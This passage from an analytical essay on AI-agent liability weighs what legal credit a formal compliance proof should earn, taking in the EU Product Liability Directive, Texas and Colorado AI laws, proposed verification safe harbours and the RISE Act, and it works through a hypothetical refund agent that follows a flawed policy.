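The directive does cover the destruction of private data. Suppose the shop also sells photo storage, and its policy tells the agent to delete an account as soon as it refunds the subscription. A customer who cancels loses ten years of family pictures, and the agent has a perfect proof of compliance. The shop could count as the manufacturer if it had the agent built for its own use. Three of the directive's defences look relevant:

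- *The law required it.* A manufacturer escapes liability if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, which the preamble explains as compliance being "precisely the reason" for the defect. The shop chose its own policy, so this defence fails.
- *Nobody could have known.* A manufacturer also escapes if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it doesn't help that the shop's manager never thought of the problem. Countries may also exclude this defence, within limits.
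- *The customer's design caused it.* The maker of a component escapes if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer.

The last defence resembles the *Spearin* rule for builders, and a compliance proof would be most useful for this defence. If the supplier made only a component and the shop wrote the deletion rule, the proof would help show that the component followed the shop's instructions. A supplier that sold a complete agent with a standard policy couldn't use this defence, because it would be the manufacturer of the whole product.

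A product that violates a mandatory safety rule is presumed defective if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Complying with every such rule does not create a presumption that the product is safe, because the court only takes the rules into account along with everything else. A company can therefore have a presumption of conformity before a regulator under the AI Act but no presumption in its favor when an injured customer sues.

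A caption saying "this proof does not cover the deletion policy" might help a reviewer, but it wouldn't protect the shop from liability to the customer either. According to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and the directive bars contracts that limit liability towards the injured person.

Once a claim against a company is plausible, courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form if that is proportionate. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A shop that relied on its proof might therefore have to hand over the trace, the formal rules and the results of any tests of the policy.

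EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In the second half of the year, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reported that three had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft laws.

### Texas and Colorado

Texas has the best example of an American defence tied to a risk framework. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It creates a rebuttable presumption that everyone used reasonable care, with or without a compliance proof.

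It also protects a defendant who discovers a violation through feedback from others, adversarial testing or certain other means. An internal review counts too if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as NIST's for generative AI. Adopting the framework is not enough for this defence, because the company must also have found the violation. This gives the company a reason to look for violations, which credit for a compliance proof might not. However, the clause does not itself require the company to fix what it finds.

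Another part of the law does encourage repairs. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and changes its internal policies as needed to prevent another. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, apart from some follow-up penalties by licensing agencies. This chance to repair offers no protection against private claims under other laws, and the refund agent's missing limit wouldn't violate the law anyway.

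Colorado moved away from such credit. Its 2024 AI act imposed a duty of reasonable care and gave companies defences, but the state repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the replacement removed both the duty and the defences. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires notices and human review for automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance. Under the bill, neither complying with these rules nor using automation is a defence to breaking other laws.

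A proof could even hurt a developer under the new Colorado law. In discrimination cases, a developer is liable only if several conditions are met, including that the customer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or configured. If the developer of a hiring agent configured a discriminatory rule, a proof that the agent followed that rule would help a rejected applicant show that the customer used the agent as configured. The law also voids some contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

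The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) quotes an April order that also covers replacement laws. The order bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

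### Proposed safe harbours

Several American states have considered giving companies some protection from liability if they volunteer for an outside assessment and pass it. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the version promoted by Fathom, the organisation behind the idea. An independent verification organisation would certify that a company met a heightened standard of care for a particular risk, such as children's safety.

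California's version, SB 813, would create a system for approving the verifiers. It stalled in 2025, but ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the legislature passed it on 30 August 2026 and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom. Anyone hoping to rely on it would need to check his decision and whether the final text gives certified companies any protection in court, since a law can set up verification without offering that protection.

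Other states have been more cautious. A Virginia law, which Fathom (2026) welcomed, only requires a state commission to evaluate the idea. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme in May. Bills in Ohio and Minnesota would license the verifiers. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, describes the verifiers' job as verifying "artificial intelligence risk mitigation", which is broader than checking whether an agent followed its rules.

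According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an Illinois statute signed in July 2026 requires large AI developers to hire independent auditors to assess whether they comply with it. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027. Because the audits are compulsory, developers don't need the promise of a safe harbour to have them done.

A federal bill, the RISE Act, would give AI developers legal credit for publishing a specification. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025, and it would shield developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the system and its limits, and a model specification, which describes how the system should behave. The developer would also have to update these documents soon after discovering a new kind of failure. The bill will lapse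 when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

The refund agent wouldn't qualify, because the shop's staff are not the kind of professionals the bill covers. The bill still illustrates the general problem that publishing a specification lets people criticise it but doesn't make it good. A developer could publish a policy with a dangerous gap and still meet the condition. Publication is most useful when readers can recognise the gap, which is presumably why the bill is limited to professionals.

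### Who could use the refund agent's proof

Contract and negligence law vary from place to place, but the proof's likely value depends mostly on who is suing whom:

| Claim | Value of the proof to the defendant | Effect of the flawed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shop against supplier, over the forty refunds | Good evidence that the supplier enforced the agreed rules | Little if the shop wrote the policy, but serious if the supplier wrote it or promised to prevent fraud |
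| Customer against shop, over a wrongly refused refund | Very little | The shop is responsible for its own policy |
| Customer against shop, over the deleted photos | Very little, because carelessness is not the test | The policy may be the defect |
| Customer against a component supplier, over the deleted photos | Support for the defence that the shop's instructions caused the defect | Helps the supplier if the shop wrote the policy |
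| Shop against certifier | Shows that the certificate was accurate | Serious if the certifier vouched for the policy or knew of the gap |

None of these defendants has immunity, and the proof is most useful to someone who didn't choose the policy. That seems right, because the proof is evidence about whether an agent followed its instructions.

The shop and its supplier can also decide by contract what credit a proof earns, without waiting for a legislature. For example, they could agree to treat a valid proof as conclusive evidence that the supplier had enforced the formal rules, and agree on who must review those rules and how often. The contract could settle which of them pays in the end, but it wouldn't reduce what a customer can claim from either.

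### Does credit encourage the right work?

Supporters of safe harbours argue that verification is expensive and companies won't pay for it without a reward. They also want certainty, because a company that doesn't know how a court will judge its precautions may avoid offering useful products or waste money on defensive paperwork.

Whether a reward helps depends on what it leaves out. Suppose that a shop's agent harms customers by $20,000 a year through breaking its rules and by $50,000 through following bad ones. A proof costs $15,000 a year and prevents all the rule-breaking. A policy review costs $10,000 and reduces the harm from bad rules to $20,000. These numbers are invented, and the table adds the shop's spending to the compensation it must pay:

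| | Neither | Proof only | Review only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop pays for all harm | $70,000 | $65,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |
| A proof gives immunity from every claim | $70,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |

Without immunity, the shop's cheapest choice is to buy the proof and do the review. With immunity, it buys the proof but skips the review, leaving its customers with $50,000 of harm. The shop's costs fall by $30,000, but the total cost to the shop and its customers rises from $45,000 to $65,000.

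The table optimistically assumes that every injured customer gets compensation. If only a quarter do, the review saves the shop $7,500 in compensation and no longer pays for itself. A safe harbour could change that by freeing a shop that did a proper review from liability for the remaining bad rules. The review would then save the shop $12,500, which is more than it costs. Customers would lose their claims, but their uncompensated losses from bad rules would fall from $37,500 to $20,000. This is a good argument for rewarding a *policy review*, as long as courts can tell a real review from a perfunctory one.

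Another objection is that credit can keep a bad standard in place. If the old radio statute had protected the owner of every tug that carried a transmitter, owners would have had little legal reason to buy receivers. Legislators can update a standard, but the EU's late AI standards show that even writing the first version can take longer than planned. Verifiers who compete for fees may also be lenient, as TRUSTe seems to have been with its privacy seals.

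It's uncertain how much a legal safe harbour would reduce scrutiny. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, people who were told they were legally responsible didn't check more carefully, so removing that responsibility might not make individual reviewers check less. But companies set review budgets, and their lawyers are more likely than reviewers to respond to a change in liability. Nobody seems to have measured whether a safe harbour changes how carefully companies review an agent's rules.

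### Conditions worth attaching

#### Credit for behaviour only

A proof could create a presumption that the agent's recorded calls satisfied the formal rules in force at the time, but not that the rules were adequate. In the case of the forty refunds, the supplier would not have to argue about whether its agent had malfunctioned, and the court could still examine the missing limit.

The presumption should be rebuttable because a proof relies on assumptions that may be false. If the lookup tool returned the date of an order's last edit, or some calls never reached the monitor, the other side should be able to show that. The proof's holder should also have to disclose which tools and versions the proof covers. Otherwise, the holder could claim credit for parts that nobody verified.

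This condition gives companies only a modest reward. A proof that prevents rule-breaking already saves them the cost of the harm, so the main extra benefit is shorter, cheaper disputes. If lawmakers think too few companies verify their agents, requiring verification would be safer than offering to excuse bad policies.

#### A continuing duty to review the policy

Broader protection could depend on regular policy reviews, but a fixed schedule isn't enough. The fraudster placed all forty orders within three weeks, so a company could have been up to date on annual reviews when the fraud began and not had another due until after it ended. As with expiry dates, a new tool or a sharp rise in refunds should bring the next review forward.

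A signed form shouldn't satisfy the duty, just as the perfunctory pump inspections didn't satisfy Hand. Better evidence would be a list of the bad outcomes reviewers searched for, the faults they found and the changes they made. A court could also ask what share of planted faults the reviewers usually catch, although a small company won't have enough reviews for a reliable figure.

#### Losing protection after a warning

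It seems hard to justify protecting a company that knew about a flaw and did nothing. But if every written warning ended the protection, managers would have a reason to discourage warnings or keep them out of the records. The 60-day repair period in the Texas law suggests a solution. A company could keep its protection for a short period after a warning if it investigated promptly and limited the agent's powers in the meantime.

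The condition must also cover signs that the company should have noticed, because otherwise a company would be safest not looking. Suppose protection ended once one customer had received three refunds in 30 days. The other 37 refunds, worth $18,130 of the $19,600, would have been unprotected. However, anyone who thought of that threshold could have put it in the refund policy. Lawmakers can't list the warning signs for every kind of agent, so a general test, such as an unexplained jump in losses, is more realistic, though it gives companies less certainty.

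Some warnings will remain hard to judge. Balancer's auditors reported a rounding flaw but couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it. A fair rule might require a company to investigate such a warning and record its reasons for accepting the risk, without making the company automatically liable if its decision turns out to be wrong.

#### Liability for whoever approved the policy

If a proof clears the supplier, someone else should answer for the rules. It makes more sense to hold the company liable than the shop's manager who approved them, because the company controls the manager's budget and workload. A law that named an individual could turn the manager into a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. A manager who can't read the formula might have approved a faithful English version of it but had no time or staff to test it.

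The approver's signature also shouldn't settle who is liable when a small shop has accepted the supplier's standard policy, because the supplier may know how that policy has failed in other shops. Liability could fall on whoever wrote the policy and could have changed it, with the shop bearing a share if it ignored a problem it was better placed than the supplier to see.

The standard should be reasonable care in choosing and reviewing the rules, at least for financial losses between businesses. A manager may knowingly accept some fraud so that honest customers get their money quickly, and a loss doesn't prove that the choice was careless. A risk estimate written before the fraud would help the manager much more than a proof that all forty refunds followed the policy.
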